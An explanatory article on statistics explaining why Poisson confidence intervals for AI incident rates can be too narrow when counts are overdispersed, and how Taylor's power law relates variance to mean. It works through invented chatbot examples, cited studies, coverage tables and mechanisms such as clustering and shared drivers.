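# Taylor's law and Poisson intervals for AI incident rates

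## What do a Poisson interval and Taylor's law each assume?

Taylor's law is the empirical finding that, in many families of related counts, the variance grows as a power of the mean. The variance measures how widely a count scatters around its mean. Ecologists established the law with insects and other organisms, and physicists later found it in internet traffic and stock trading. It matters for AI safety statistics because analysts often turn a count of AI incidents into a rate and put a Poisson interval around it. A Poisson interval is a confidence interval that assumes the variance of the count equals its mean. If the variance is larger, the interval is too narrow, and a rise or fall in incidents can look better established than it is.

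Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, as defined by a particular database or reporting rule. These definitions differ, so the same near miss can count as an incident in one source but not in another. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harm events and near misses, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, similarly includes alleged harms and alleged near harms, according to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts events that could plausibly lead to an incident in a separate category, AI hazards.

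Suppose a database lists 12 incidents with customer-service chatbots in one year (the numbers are invented). The year is the window, the fixed period over which someone counts incidents. If the chatbots held 4 million conversations that year, those conversations are the exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per window or per unit of exposure, meaning the average over many years run under the same conditions. Nobody observes that average, but the obvious estimates from this one year are 12 incidents a year or 3 per million conversations.

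Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, explains on its safety page that collision counts have to be adjusted for exposure, which here means miles driven. A growing fleet drives more miles and has more collisions, so the number of collisions can rise while the rate per mile falls.

### When a count is Poisson

The Poisson process is the simplest model of events scattered over time. Its conditions are that incidents occur independently of one another, that they occur one at a time, and that the rate is a known quantity and not itself subject to chance. The equality of variance and mean follows in a few lines. Cut the window into n slices so short that each holds at most one incident, and let p be the probability of an incident in any one slice. The count then has a binomial distribution, with

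mean = np and variance = np(1 − p).

As the slices get shorter with np held fixed at μ, p approaches 0 and 1 − p approaches 1, so the variance np(1 − p) approaches μ, which is also the mean. The probability of exactly y incidents approaches e^(−μ) μ^y / y!, whose only parameter is μ.

A Poisson interval allows the incident rate to vary within the window. McGill University's course notes *The Poisson Distribution* (2003) state that a sum of independent Poisson counts with different means is also Poisson. A chatbot that causes more incidents in December than in June can therefore still have a Poisson yearly total, as long as the expected December excess is the same every year rather than varying randomly.

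The dispersion ratio, D, is the natural check on the Poisson assumption. It is the variance of a count divided by its mean. A Poisson count has D = 1, and statisticians call anything above 1 overdispersed. The McGill notes include two old data sets that illustrate the difference. Horse kicks killed 122 men in 200 corps-years of army records (ten corps over twenty years), and the mean and variance were both 0.61, so D is 1. In Northern Ireland, 708 bus drivers had 1,623 accidents in three years, with a mean of 2.29 and a variance of 3.45, so D is about 1.5. More drivers had very few or very many accidents than a Poisson distribution predicts, apparently because some were more prone to accidents than others. For example, 117 drivers had no accidents, compared with about 72 expected under a Poisson distribution.

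Counting the wrong thing can easily break the condition that events come one at a time. According to the same notes, the yearly number of plane crashes is close to Poisson, apart from changes in safety and in the number of flights, but the yearly number of deaths is not, because one crash can add hundreds to the total. An AI incident count breaks the condition in the same way if one faulty software update leads to forty complaints and the database enters each separately.

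### The exact interval

A Poisson interval for a count c consists of every mean that c does not make implausible. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the mean at which a count of c or more would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper limit is the mean at which a count of c or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. One could find both by trial and error. There is also a direct route through the chi-squared distribution, a standard distribution indexed by a number called its degrees of freedom (df):

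lower limit = ½ × the 2.5% quantile of chi-squared with 2c df

upper limit = ½ × the 97.5% quantile of chi-squared with 2(c + 1) df

The Poisson and chi-squared distributions are linked through waiting times. At least c incidents occur by the end of the window exactly when the c-th incident arrives by then. In a Poisson process, the waiting time until the c-th incident, multiplied by twice the incident rate, has a chi-squared distribution with 2c degrees of freedom.

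| Incidents counted | Lower limit | Upper limit | Shortcut: c ± 1.96√c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ½ × 7.38 = 3.69 | 0 to 0 |
| 12 | ½ × 12.40 = 6.20 | ½ × 41.92 = 20.96 | 5.2 to 18.8 |
| 100 | ½ × 162.7 = 81.4 | ½ × 243.3 = 121.6 | 80.4 to 119.6 |

The limits for 0 and 12 match those in McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, which tabulates limits for every count up to 30. When there are no incidents, the lower limit has no quantile to look up, so it is set to zero by convention. The last column is the usual normal approximation. Its interval has no width at a count of 0, and both its limits are too low at 12, but by 100 it is close to the exact interval. McGill University's *Approximate CI's for mean, µ, of a Poisson distribution* also finds this, with an exact interval of 81 to 122 and an approximate one of 80 to 120.

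The 12 chatbot incidents are therefore compatible with a rate of 6.2 to 21.0 a year. Dividing by the 4 million conversations gives 1.6 to 5.2 incidents per million conversations.

"Exact" describes how one computes the limits, and does not mean that the interval contains the true mean in precisely 95% of repeated samples. The reason, given in McMaster University's notes *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, is that the upper limit is never below 3.69, so it is always above any true mean smaller than that. If the count is Poisson, the exact interval is, if anything, wider than it needs to be for 95% coverage.

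Waymo computes Poisson intervals for the crash rates of its self-driving cars, using what it calls a "Poisson Exact method". Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and it reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, or about 182 crashes. For illustration, the exact interval for a count of 182 is roughly 156 to 210, or 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 per million miles, so even an interval twice as wide would still be far below it. The width matters much more when comparing two consecutive years with similar incident rates.

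Notice what went into these calculations. The count did, and nothing else. Take two invented years of monthly chatbot incidents:

- Year A: 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1
- Year B: 0, 0, 7, 0, 1, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0

Both years add up to 12, so both have a mean of 1 a month and get the interval from 6.2 to 21.0. But the squared deviations from the mean add up to 10 in year A and 48 in year B. Dividing by 11 (one less than the number of months) gives variances of 0.9 and 4.4, which are also the dispersion ratios because the mean is 1. The Poisson assumption looks fine for year A but bad for year B. The interval is the same for both because it is calculated from the total alone, with the variance assumed rather than estimated from the monthly counts, so it doesn't change when those counts contradict the assumption.

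### Taylor's law

Taylor's law replaces "variance equals mean" with a more flexible relation:

variance = a × mean^b

or, after taking logarithms,

log(variance) = log(a) + b × log(mean).

When the variance is plotted against the mean on logarithmic axes, with one point for each count in the set, the points fall along a straight line with slope b, the Taylor exponent. The constant a is the variance where the mean is 1. Doubling the mean multiplies the variance by 2^b, which is 2 when b is 1, about 2.8 when b is 1.5, and 4 when b is 2.

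Taylor's law relates the variance to the mean across a set of counts. Cohen, Xu and Schuster (2013), in *Stochastic multiplicative population growth predicts and interprets Taylor's power law*, state it for the densities of "a set of comparable populations". A single count has one mean and one variance, which give only one point on a log-log plot, too few to determine the law's line.

Taylor's law is named after L. R. Taylor, a British ecologist who published the relation in *Nature* in March 1961. *Aggregation, Variance and the Mean* (Taylor, 1961) drew on other people's field counts, including ticks on sheep, worms in soil and fish in the sea. According to *Taylor's Power Law* (Xu, 2015), the 24 data sets covered at least 22 species, and a straight line on logarithmic axes described them well. The relation was of practical interest because analysis of variance, then the standard way to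 compare experimental groups, requires the groups to have equal variances. Biologists kept finding that theirs did not, and wanted a transformation that would make them equal.

Chester Bliss fitted the same equation to Japanese beetle larvae in 1941, before Taylor used it. M. S. Bartlett had proposed a different curve in 1936, with one term in the mean and another in its square. Eisler, Bartos and Kertész (2007), in *Fluctuation scaling in complex systems*, credit H. Fairfield Smith's 1938 work on crop yields, but Xu found that Smith's paper relates the variance to plot size, not to mean yield. Taylor applied the equation more broadly, and researchers have since confirmed the pattern in thousands of species, but they don't agree on why it holds.

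Ecologists read b as a measure of clumping. In *Six Decades Post-Discovery of Taylor's Power Law*, Ma and Taylor (2025) interpret an exponent above 1 as aggregation, 1 as randomness and below 1 as even spacing. R. A. J. Taylor, the entomologist who co-wrote that review, treats b = 1 as the Poisson baseline in an interview, Golden Software's *What is Taylor's Power Law?*, and adds that complete randomness is rare. But a Poisson count requires a = 1 as well as b = 1. If b = 1 and a = 3, the variance is three times the mean at every size of count, so every Poisson interval is too narrow even though the exponent indicates randomness.

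The constant a also depends on the counting method and the units. Taylor (1970), in *Aggregation and the transformation of counts of Aphis fabae Scop, on beans*, found an exponent of 1.72 for aphid colonies on bean stems under several sampling methods, but a differed between methods. Multiplying every count by a constant k leaves b unchanged but changes a to a × k^(2 − b). So a value of a estimated from incidents per million miles does not directly measure D, which is meaningful only for counts of whole incidents.

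Physicists usually write the law for the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, with an exponent α:

standard deviation = constant × mean^α

Squaring both sides shows that b = 2α. Eisler and colleagues report that α mostly lies between ½ and 1, so b mostly lies between 1 and 2. Someone who mistakes α = 0.8 for b would conclude that large counts vary less than Poisson counts, when b is actually 1.6 and they vary more.

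Taylor's law is a power law relating the variance of counts to their mean. It does not imply that the sizes of incidents follow a power-law distribution, in which a few enormous events account for much of the harm. The number of people harmed in each incident could have such a distribution while the number of incidents per year was Poisson. The number of incidents could also be badly overdispersed even if each one harmed exactly one person.

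### Across units or across periods

To get the mean and variance for each point on a Taylor plot, one has to decide what to average over. Eisler and colleagues distinguish two procedures. In temporal scaling, one computes the mean and variance of each unit's activity over time, such as the traffic through an internet router, and then compares units. In ensemble scaling, one groups units of similar size at a fixed time and computes the mean and variance within each group.

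A Poisson interval for a yearly rate describes variation over time, or how much the count might have differed if the same year had run again. It doesn't measure differences between units. The bus drivers had a D of 1.5 across drivers, but each driver's accidents may have been Poisson around that driver's own rate, in which case a Poisson interval for one driver would be fine.

Even when every variance is taken over time, Taylor's law has two versions. The first compares units, such as species, systems or categories. Chatbots, driverless cars and face recognition would each give one point, the mean and variance of that category's monthly counts. The second compares periods within a single series, and each year gives one point, calculated from its twelve monthly counts. Eisler and colleagues mention cosmic radiation measurements of this second kind, in which researchers cut one long record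 into pieces and found larger fluctuations in the more active pieces. The two versions can have different exponents. A forecaster would want to know whether a category of AI incident will become more erratic as it grows, and that does not follow from busy categories being more erratic than quiet ones.

For either version, dividing Taylor's law by the mean gives the dispersion ratio:

D = a × mean^(b − 1)

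Taylor's law affects a Poisson interval only through D, and the exponent alone does not determine D. At a mean of 12 incidents, a = 1 and b = 1.5 give a D of √12, or about 3.5. At the same mean, a = 0.5 and b = 1.3 give a D of about 1.05, so the Poisson interval is nearly correct, but the same a and b give a D of about 2 at a mean of 100. The interval's accuracy for any set of AI incident counts therefore depends on how large D is at their mean.

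## How much too narrow is a Poisson interval when counts are overdispersed?

If a count has dispersion ratio D, its interval should be about √D times as wide as the Poisson interval. If the expected count is μ, the variance is Dμ and the standard deviation is √D × √μ, but the Poisson interval is based on a standard deviation of only √μ. When D is 4, the Poisson interval is about half as wide as it should be.

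A narrower interval has lower coverage, which is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. When the count c is fairly large, the 95% Poisson interval is close to c ± 1.96√μ, so it contains μ whenever c is within 1.96√μ of μ. But the real standard deviation is √D × √μ, so that margin is only 1.96/√D standard deviations. If the count is roughly normal,

coverage ≈ 2Φ(1.96/√D) − 1

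where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For D = 4, 1.96/√4 is 0.98 and Φ(0.98) is 0.8365, which gives 67%.

| D | Width needed, as a multiple of the Poisson width | Actual coverage of a 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 83% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 46% |

At D = 1.5, the interval already misses the true value about twice as often as it should, so waiting until D exceeds 2 to worry about overdispersion, as one rule of thumb suggests, is too lenient. Meng, Max and Vaida (2026), in *Modeling Risks with Masked Causes and Variable Exposure*, found similar results when they simulated intervals for the ratio of two rates. Their 95% Poisson intervals covered the true ratio 88.5% to 91.6% of the time at D = 1.5, and as little as 70.5% at D = 3, where the formula gives 74%. Epidemiologists routinely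 make the √D adjustment. For example, *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) applies it to every interval calculated from real surveillance data.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports variances 12 to 14 times the mean for self-driving and deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database. With that much overdispersion, a 95% Poisson interval would cover the true value only 40% to 43% of the time. I would not apply that variance-to-mean ratio to every count from the database.

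Of the 128 months studied, 57% had no self-driving incidents. A Poisson count with the same mean (75 incidents in 128 months) would be zero in 56% of months. The negative binomial, a common model for overdispersed counts, would be zero in about 88% of months at D = 12. Monthly self-driving incident counts therefore look much closer to Poisson than the reported ratio suggests.

D should measure how much the count would vary if the same period were repeated. Analysts usually estimate it from the variation between months, which also includes any trend. Suppose the expected number of incidents rises steadily from 5 in January to 16 in December, and each month's count is Poisson. The monthly mean is 10.5, but the variance across months is about 10.5 + 13 = 23.5, so D appears to be 23.5/10.5 ≈ 2.2. The yearly total is still Poisson, with D = 1, and its Poisson interval is correct. Germán Rodríguez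 gives a related warning in course notes, using an example where a D of 1.829 makes standard errors 35% larger. Multiplying by √D treats every departure from the model as random noise, so the analyst needs to be confident in the model of the mean.

### Where the normal approximation fails

The √D rule works poorly for small counts. Year B in the chatbot example had 12 incidents and a D of about 4.4, so the rule gives a margin of 1.96 × √(4.4 × 12), or about 14. The interval would run from −2 to 26, but an incident rate cannot be negative. According to McGill University's notes, the problem is mainly at the lower limit, where the Poisson distribution is skewed unless the count is large.

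The coverage formula can also be far off. For illustration, take a negative binomial count with D = 4 and use the exact Poisson interval:

- If the expected count is 12, the interval contains 12 for any count from 6 to 19. Those counts have a total probability of 70%, close to the formula's 67%.
- If the expected count is 1, the interval contains 1 for any count from 0 to 3. Those counts have a total probability of 91%, far above 67%.

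Coverage is higher in the sparse case because 63% of windows have no incidents, and the interval for a count of zero runs from 0 to 3.69, which includes the true rate. The interval misses only when the count is 4 or more, and it then lies entirely above the true rate. This happens in about 9% of windows, compared with 2% for a Poisson count. An analyst who looks only at the unusual months would often overestimate the rate.

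Menssen, Dammann and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data*, found a similar imbalance in simulations of intervals for a future count. When the mean was 5 and the counts were overdispersed, future counts almost never fell below the lower limit of a symmetric interval, so nearly all the errors were counts above the upper limit.

### What Taylor's law adds

Under Taylor's law, D = a × mean^(b − 1), so the coverage formula becomes

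coverage ≈ 2Φ(1.96 / √(a × mean^(b − 1))) − 1.

The table applies this to invented values of a and b. The results for an expected count of 4 are rough because the normal approximation is poor at that count.

| a | b | Expected count | D | Coverage of a 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | √4 = 2 | 83% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 100 | √100 = 10 | 46% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 or 100 | 3 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 99.8% |
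| 0.2 | 1.5 | 100 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 83% |

With a = 3 and b = 1, coverage is about 74% whether the expected count is 4 or 100. With a = 0.2 and b = 1.5, the interval is too wide for expected counts below 25 and too narrow for those above it. The exponent determines how quickly the error changes as counts grow, but not how large it is at a given count.

Values of D below 1 are less common, but they do occur in real data. Menssen and colleagues estimated D for relapses among multiple sclerosis patients at each of 36 German centres and got values from 0.70 to 3.39, with five centres below 1. At D = 0.70, a 95% Poisson interval would have about 98% coverage. In *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils*, Poisson tests that should have had a 5% false-positive rate also erred in both directions, with rates from 0 to 55%.

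Under Taylor's law with b above 1, larger counts reduce relative uncertainty less than they would under a Poisson model. For a Poisson count, the standard deviation as a share of the mean falls from 50% at a mean of 4 to 10% at a mean of 100. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, it falls only from 71% to 32%. The interval for a count of 100 is then roughly 38 to 162, compared with an exact Poisson interval of 81 to 122. If b were 2, relative uncertainty would not fall at all as the mean grew.

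A value of D estimated from quiet periods can therefore be too small for busy ones. In the same example, an analyst who estimated D = 2 at a mean of 4 and used it at a mean of 100 would get an interval with 62% coverage. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues describe a practical case in *Taylor's power law and the statistical modelling of infectious disease data*. Public Health England's outbreak detection system allowed for overdispersion but assumed that variance was proportional to the mean, so they concluded that its alarm would go off too often for organisms with a high Taylor exponent. They expected little trouble for exponents below about 1.4, unless the organism was very common.

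Taylor's law also has to be adjusted for the length of the window. Suppose monthly counts follow the law with a = 1 and b = 1.5, and the monthly mean is 4, so D is 2. If the months are independent and have the same mean, the mean and variance of the yearly total are both 12 times the monthly values, so D is still 2. Putting the yearly mean of 48 into the monthly equation would wrongly give a D of 6.9. Enki and colleagues give the general rule that adding n independent windows leaves b unchanged but multiplies a by n^(1 − b). Here a falls from 1 to 12^(−0.5), or 0.29, and 0.29 × √48 is 2. If a bad month tends to follow another bad month, the yearly D will be larger than the monthly one.

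### What the interval is supposed to contain

So far, the true value has been the expected count over many repeats of the window. That is only one of three things an analyst might want to know from a single year's count:

- the underlying rate in the observed year, meaning the unobserved rate that generated that year's incidents
- the long-run mean rate, averaged over many years
- the number of incidents next year

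*Confidence and Prediction Intervals for Generalised Linear Accident Models* similarly distinguishes the true accident rate at a given level of traffic from the number of accidents at a new road site.

Take a system that averages 100 incidents a year with D = 4, and suppose that the overdispersion comes entirely from an underlying rate that varies randomly between years. Each year's count is Poisson around that year's rate. Statistics notes from Purdue University show that the variances add:

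variance of the count = mean + variance of the underlying rate.

The count has a variance of 400, of which 100 is Poisson variation and 300 comes from the changing rate. If this year's underlying rate is 130, the count is Poisson with mean 130, and a Poisson interval contains 130 about 95% of the time. The interval is therefore correct for this year's rate, but it contains the long-run mean of 100 in only about 67% of years because it leaves out the variation between years.

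The Poisson interval is even less likely to contain next year's count, because both years' counts vary. The difference between them has a variance of 400 + 400 = 800, or a standard deviation of 28, while the interval extends only about 20 in each direction. It contains next year's count about 51% of the time. Even with D = 1, it would do so only 83% of the time, because a confidence interval for a mean is not designed to contain a new count.

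Suppose instead that the underlying rate never changes, but incidents arrive in clusters. Faulty updates occur 25 times a year on average, and each causes exactly four incidents. The mean is 4 × 25 = 100 and the variance is 4² × 25 = 400, so D is again 4. Here the Poisson interval is too narrow even for the observed year's underlying rate, because that rate equals the long-run mean.

| What the interval should contain | Poisson count (D = 1) | Varying rate (D = 4) | Clusters of four (D = 4) |
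|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying rate in the observed year | 95% | 95% | 67% |
| Long-run mean rate | 95% | 67% | 67% |
| Next year's count | 83% | 51% | 51% |

An analyst may not be able to tell a varying rate from clustered incidents using yearly totals alone, because both can produce the same mean and variance. The analyst would also have to check whether several incidents share a cause.

More years of data improve the estimate of the long-run mean, but they improve the prediction of next year's count much less. If n independent years each have mean μ and dispersion ratio D, their average has variance Dμ/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The variance for predicting the next count is Dμ/n + Dμ, which never falls below Dμ. When Menssen and colleagues tested control limits that use the Poisson variance to judge a new count, coverage fell as low as 58%. Their most difficult setting had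 D = 5 and five past groups. The prediction variance there is 5 × (1 + 1/5) = 6 times the Poisson variance, and the normal approximation also gives 58% coverage.

### False alarms when comparing two periods

Suppose an AI system has 100 incidents one year and 130 the next, with the same exposure. The usual Poisson test divides the difference by the square root of the total:

z = (130 − 100) / √(100 + 130) = 1.98.

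The z statistic is just above 1.96, so the rise is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048). If D is 4 in both years, the standard error doubles, z falls to 0.99 and p rises to 0.32. A difference this large would then be unremarkable even if the long-run rate had not changed.

The false-alarm rate of the Poisson test is 100% minus the coverage in the first table. It is about 33% at D = 4 and 54% at D = 10. Suppose an analyst compares 12 incident categories across two years, and every category has D = 4 and an unchanged long-run mean. The analyst should expect about four "significant" changes, compared with 0.6 if the counts were Poisson.

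Whether such a result is a false alarm depends on the claim. If the underlying rate varies between years, it may well have been higher in the second year, and the test can correctly detect that, but it would be a mistake to treat the rise as a lasting change. If incidents arrive in clusters, the underlying rate may not have changed at all.

Horton, Kim and Saitz (2007), in *A cautionary note regarding count models of alcohol consumption*, measured false alarms directly. They simulated trials with two groups of 100 people whose drinking came from the same distribution, ran 2,500 trials for each distribution, and tested for a difference at the 5% level. The √D rule predicts their results well:

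| D | False alarms in the simulations | Predicted by the √D rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 17% |
| 2.7 | 22.5% | 23% |
| 8 | 46.7% | 49% |
| 14 | 58.4% | 60% |

They also reanalysed a real trial of a brief counselling session for hospital patients with unhealthy alcohol use. After three months, the control group averaged 4.98 drinks a day and the counselled group 4.36. The Poisson test gave p = 0.018, but seven other methods gave values from 0.46 to 0.81. The variances in the two groups imply a combined D of about 12. Dividing the Poisson z of 2.36 by √12 gives 0.68, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5.

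A much smaller D can also change a conclusion. Meng and colleagues compared concussion rates between sports among 6,379 children, with D between 1.76 and 1.89. The rate per hour of play for track and running was 0.15 times the rate for the children's other sports. The Poisson interval for that ratio was 0.024 to 0.939, which excludes 1 and so indicates a real difference. After they adjusted for overdispersion, the interval widened to 0.013 to 1.709, which includes 1.

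## Why would variance grow as a power of the mean?

A count is Poisson only if incidents occur one at a time and their rate does not vary randomly. If either condition fails, the variance is larger, and how the condition fails determines how the extra variance grows with the mean. The AI examples here are hypotheses about what could produce each pattern, not findings about real incidents.

### Incidents that arrive in clusters

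Suppose a company puts out faulty software releases at random, λ a year on average, and each causes K incidents, where K differs independently from release to release. The yearly count is a sum with a random number of terms. Eisler and colleagues give a general formula for the variance of such a sum, which for independent terms becomes

variance = E[releases] × Var(K) + Var(releases) × E[K]²

where E means the average and Var the variance. The first term comes from differences in cluster size, and the second from the changing number of releases. If the number of releases is Poisson, its mean and variance are both λ, so

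variance = λ × (Var(K) + E[K]²) = λ × E[K²].

The mean count is λ × E[K]. Dividing the variance by the mean gives

D = E[K²] / E[K].

Suppose nine out of ten faulty releases cause one incident each and the tenth causes 11. Then E[K] = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 and E[K²] = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 121 = 13, with the rare large clusters contributing 12.1 of the 13. This gives D = 13/2 = 6.5. A 95% Poisson interval would then cover the long-run mean only about 56% of the time, even though most faulty releases cause a single incident.

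D does not depend on λ, because λ cancels. A company with twice as many faulty releases has twice the mean and twice the variance, so D is still 6.5. On a Taylor plot, companies that differ only in λ lie on a line with b = 1 and a = 6.5.

The exponent rises above 1 if clusters also get larger as they become more numerous. Eisler and colleagues illustrate this with coins. Group i contains i coins, each with 0 on one side and the number i on the other, and one tosses them all and adds up the results. The mean total is proportional to i × i = i², while the variance is proportional to i × i² = i³, so b = 3/2. More generally, if the average cluster size grows as the number of clusters to the power β, then

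b = 1 + β/(1 + β).

They report that on the New York Stock Exchange, the average value of a trade grew roughly as the 0.65 power of the number of trades. The formula gives b ≈ 1.39, and the measured exponent over very short windows was 1.38.

AI incidents might behave similarly if large providers have both more releases and more users affected by each faulty release. A scam campaign that uses one cloned voice on hundreds of victims would also be a cluster, but only if the database records each victim separately. If it records the whole campaign as one incident, K is 1 and this source of overdispersion disappears.

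### An underlying rate that varies

Now suppose that incidents do occur one at a time, but the underlying rate changes randomly from month to month, perhaps because the company keeps replacing the model. As in the earlier example of a rate that changes between years, the variance of the count is the mean plus the variance of the underlying rate. This follows from the law of total variance, because the count is Poisson at any given rate. To compare rates of different sizes, define the heterogeneity coefficient Ω as the variance of the underlying rate divided by its squared mean. Then

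variance = mean + Ω × mean²

and D = 1 + Ω × mean. If Ω is 0.1, the standard deviation of the rate is √0.1, or about 32% of its mean. The table shows what happens as the mean grows with Ω fixed. Its last column is the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes, 1 + Ω × mean / (1 + Ω × mean).

| Mean count | Variance with Ω = 0.1 | D | Slope at that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
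| 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 | 11 | 1.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 + 100,000 = 101,000 | 101 | 1.99 |

The slope is close to 1 when the mean is well below 1/Ω (here 10) and close to 2 when it is well above. At a mean of 1, a 32% change in the rate is about a third of an incident, which is less than the Poisson standard deviation of 1. At a mean of 100, the same percentage change is 32 incidents, about three times the Poisson standard deviation of 10.

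The curve bends, so this is not strictly Taylor's law. But an analyst whose categories had means between 3 and 30 could easily mistake the curve for a straight line with b of about 1.5.

Even when the mean is high, the exponent is near 2 only if the rate varies. In *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*, Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026) found an example in scientific articles. Words like "the" and "a" are very common, but their exponent is close to 1 because they make up nearly the same share of every article. The exponent is about 2 for other common words, whose use depends on the subject.

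Changes in exposure can also raise Ω. Allegri and colleagues derive a formula for samples of varying size that applies directly to AI use. If the rate per conversation has coefficient Ω₁, the number of conversations has coefficient Ω₂, and the two vary independently, the combined coefficient is Ω₁ + Ω₂ + Ω₁Ω₂. With both at 0.1, it is 0.21. An AI system that was equally safe every month could therefore have overdispersed incident counts just because its use varied. Adjusting for exposure would remove that part of the overdispersion. The share of incidents that people report, which is usually not measured, acts as another such factor if it varies.

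### A driver shared by many categories

A wave of press attention to AI might raise the counts of many categories together, because incidents with chatbots, driverless cars and face-recognition systems could all become more likely to reach a database. Suppose that attention multiplies every category's rate by the same random factor, with mean 1 and variance Ω. Each category's variance is then mean + Ω × mean², so all the categories lie on a single curve, whose slope on log-log axes approaches 2 for categories with high means.

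Eisler and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation in which tokens move at random over a network of 20,000 nodes and the count at each node is its number of visits. With a fixed number of tokens, the exponent b was 1. When the number of tokens varied randomly from run to run, the counts at all nodes rose and fell together, and the fitted b moved towards 2 as that variation increased. Eisler and colleagues do not regard values between 1 and 2 as true exponents, because the fitted line averages over a bend in the curve.

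A shared driver matters even more for totals. Take ten categories, each with a mean of 10 incidents and Ω = 0.1, so that each has a variance of 20:

- If their rates vary independently, the variances add up to 200. The total has a mean of 100, so D is 2.
- If their rates rise and fall together, the total behaves like one category with a mean of 100. Its variance is 100 + 0.1 × 100² = 1,100, so D is 11.

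Fluctuations in the categories partly cancel in the sum if they are independent, but not if they are shared. If they are shared, an analyst who estimated D for each category and applied it to the database total would get an interval that is much too narrow. Checking whether the categories have high counts in the same months would help to tell whether the fluctuations are shared.

Partly shared variation gives an exponent b between 1 and 2. Trees in the same region tend to produce many seeds in the same years, and the correlation between sites remains positive over more than 1,000 kilometres. Eisler and colleagues used how slowly the correlation fades with distance to predict a b of 1.6 for yearly seed counts. Three data sets gave values of 1.80 to 1.94, so the correlation accounts for much, but not all, of the rise above 1.

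An exponent near 2 may also reveal little about the system under study. In one yeast experiment, researchers synchronised the cells' growth cycles before measuring gene activity. Eisler and colleagues argue that this synchronisation alone would produce b = 2, so the exponent cannot support any particular theory of how genes work. Similarly, if press attention drove AI incident counts, b would depend more on the news cycle than on the safety of the systems.

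### Random multiplicative growth

With a constant Ω, the slope never exceeds 2. It can exceed 2 when uncertainty accumulates over time, as in the Lewontin–Cohen model of population growth, which Cohen and colleagues connected to Taylor's law. This model multiplies the population size at each step by an independent random factor with mean M and variance V.

Start from a size of 1. After t steps, the mean size is M^t. The average squared factor is V + M², so the average squared size is (V + M²)^t. Subtracting the squared mean gives

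variance = (V + M²)^t − M^(2t).

The first term grows faster than the second, or shrinks more slowly, and eventually dominates. The logarithm of the variance is then about t × log(V + M²), while the logarithm of the mean is t × log(M). Their ratio is the Taylor exponent:

b = log(V + M²) / log(M).

Suppose the number of people using an AI product either rises by 40% or falls by 20% each month, with equal probability, and the product's underlying incident rate is proportional to its number of users. Then the monthly growth factor has mean M = 1.1 and variance V = 0.09, and the exponent is b = log(1.30)/log(1.1) ≈ 2.75. The exponent is above 2 whenever M is above 1, and below 2 whenever M is below 1. If M is exactly 1, the mean incident rate never changes, so the exponent can't be calculated.

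The slope is steep because Ω itself grows over time. After t months it equals (1 + V/M²)^t − 1, which in this example is 0.07 after one month and 1.4 after twelve. Products that started out identical drift further apart, even relative to their rising average.

The formula is a long-run limit and can take a long time to become accurate. In the same example, the slope after twelve months is still about 3.3. Cohen and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested the model on six plots in a New York forest, surveyed about every five years from 1931 to 2009. The number of trees fell from 551 to 221, and the model's estimate of b was below 2, as it should be for a shrinking population. But the long-run formula reproduced the observed variances only after a correction for the limited number of surveys.

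The model is also hard to apply to AI incidents because its variance is taken across many comparable populations at the same moment, like the six plots. One could compare a large set of similar products launched together, but AI incidents as a whole have only one history. The variance of the monthly counts in that history mixes growth with random variation, so the formula for b does not apply to it.

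### Convergence to Tweedie distributions

Some statisticians think Taylor's law is common because of a theorem similar to the central limit theorem, which explains why the bell curve is common. Under the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities with finite variance approaches a normal distribution, almost regardless of how each quantity is distributed. A trait with many small causes, such as height, would therefore be roughly normal, and explaining this doesn't require a special theory of height.

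It concerns exponential dispersion models, a broad class of distributions in which the variance is a constant times some function of the mean. The Tweedie distributions, named after the British statistician Maurice Tweedie, are the members for which that function is a power:

variance = constant × mean^p.

The Tweedie family includes the normal distribution (p = 0), the Poisson (p = 1) and the gamma, a skewed distribution for positive quantities (p = 2). For p between 1 and 2, a Tweedie variable is the total size of a Poisson-distributed number of clusters, each with a gamma-distributed size. Eisler and colleagues point out that this is the cluster mechanism again, with cluster size related to the number of clusters by a power law.

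Enki and colleagues state the convergence theorem for an exponential dispersion model whose variance is approximately proportional to mean^p when the mean is very large or very small. As the variable is rescaled further, its distribution approaches the Tweedie distribution with that p. The proof in *Discrete Dispersion Models and Their Tweedie Asymptotics* (2014) relies on showing that the variance functions converge.

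For example, suppose a count has variance mean + Ω × mean². If it is measured in units of u incidents, and its mean grows in proportion to u, the rescaled mean stays at m and the rescaled variance is m/u + Ω × m². As u grows without limit, the first term, which is the Poisson variation, shrinks to zero. This leaves only the squared term, so p is 2. If the count is negative binomial, the limit is the gamma distribution.

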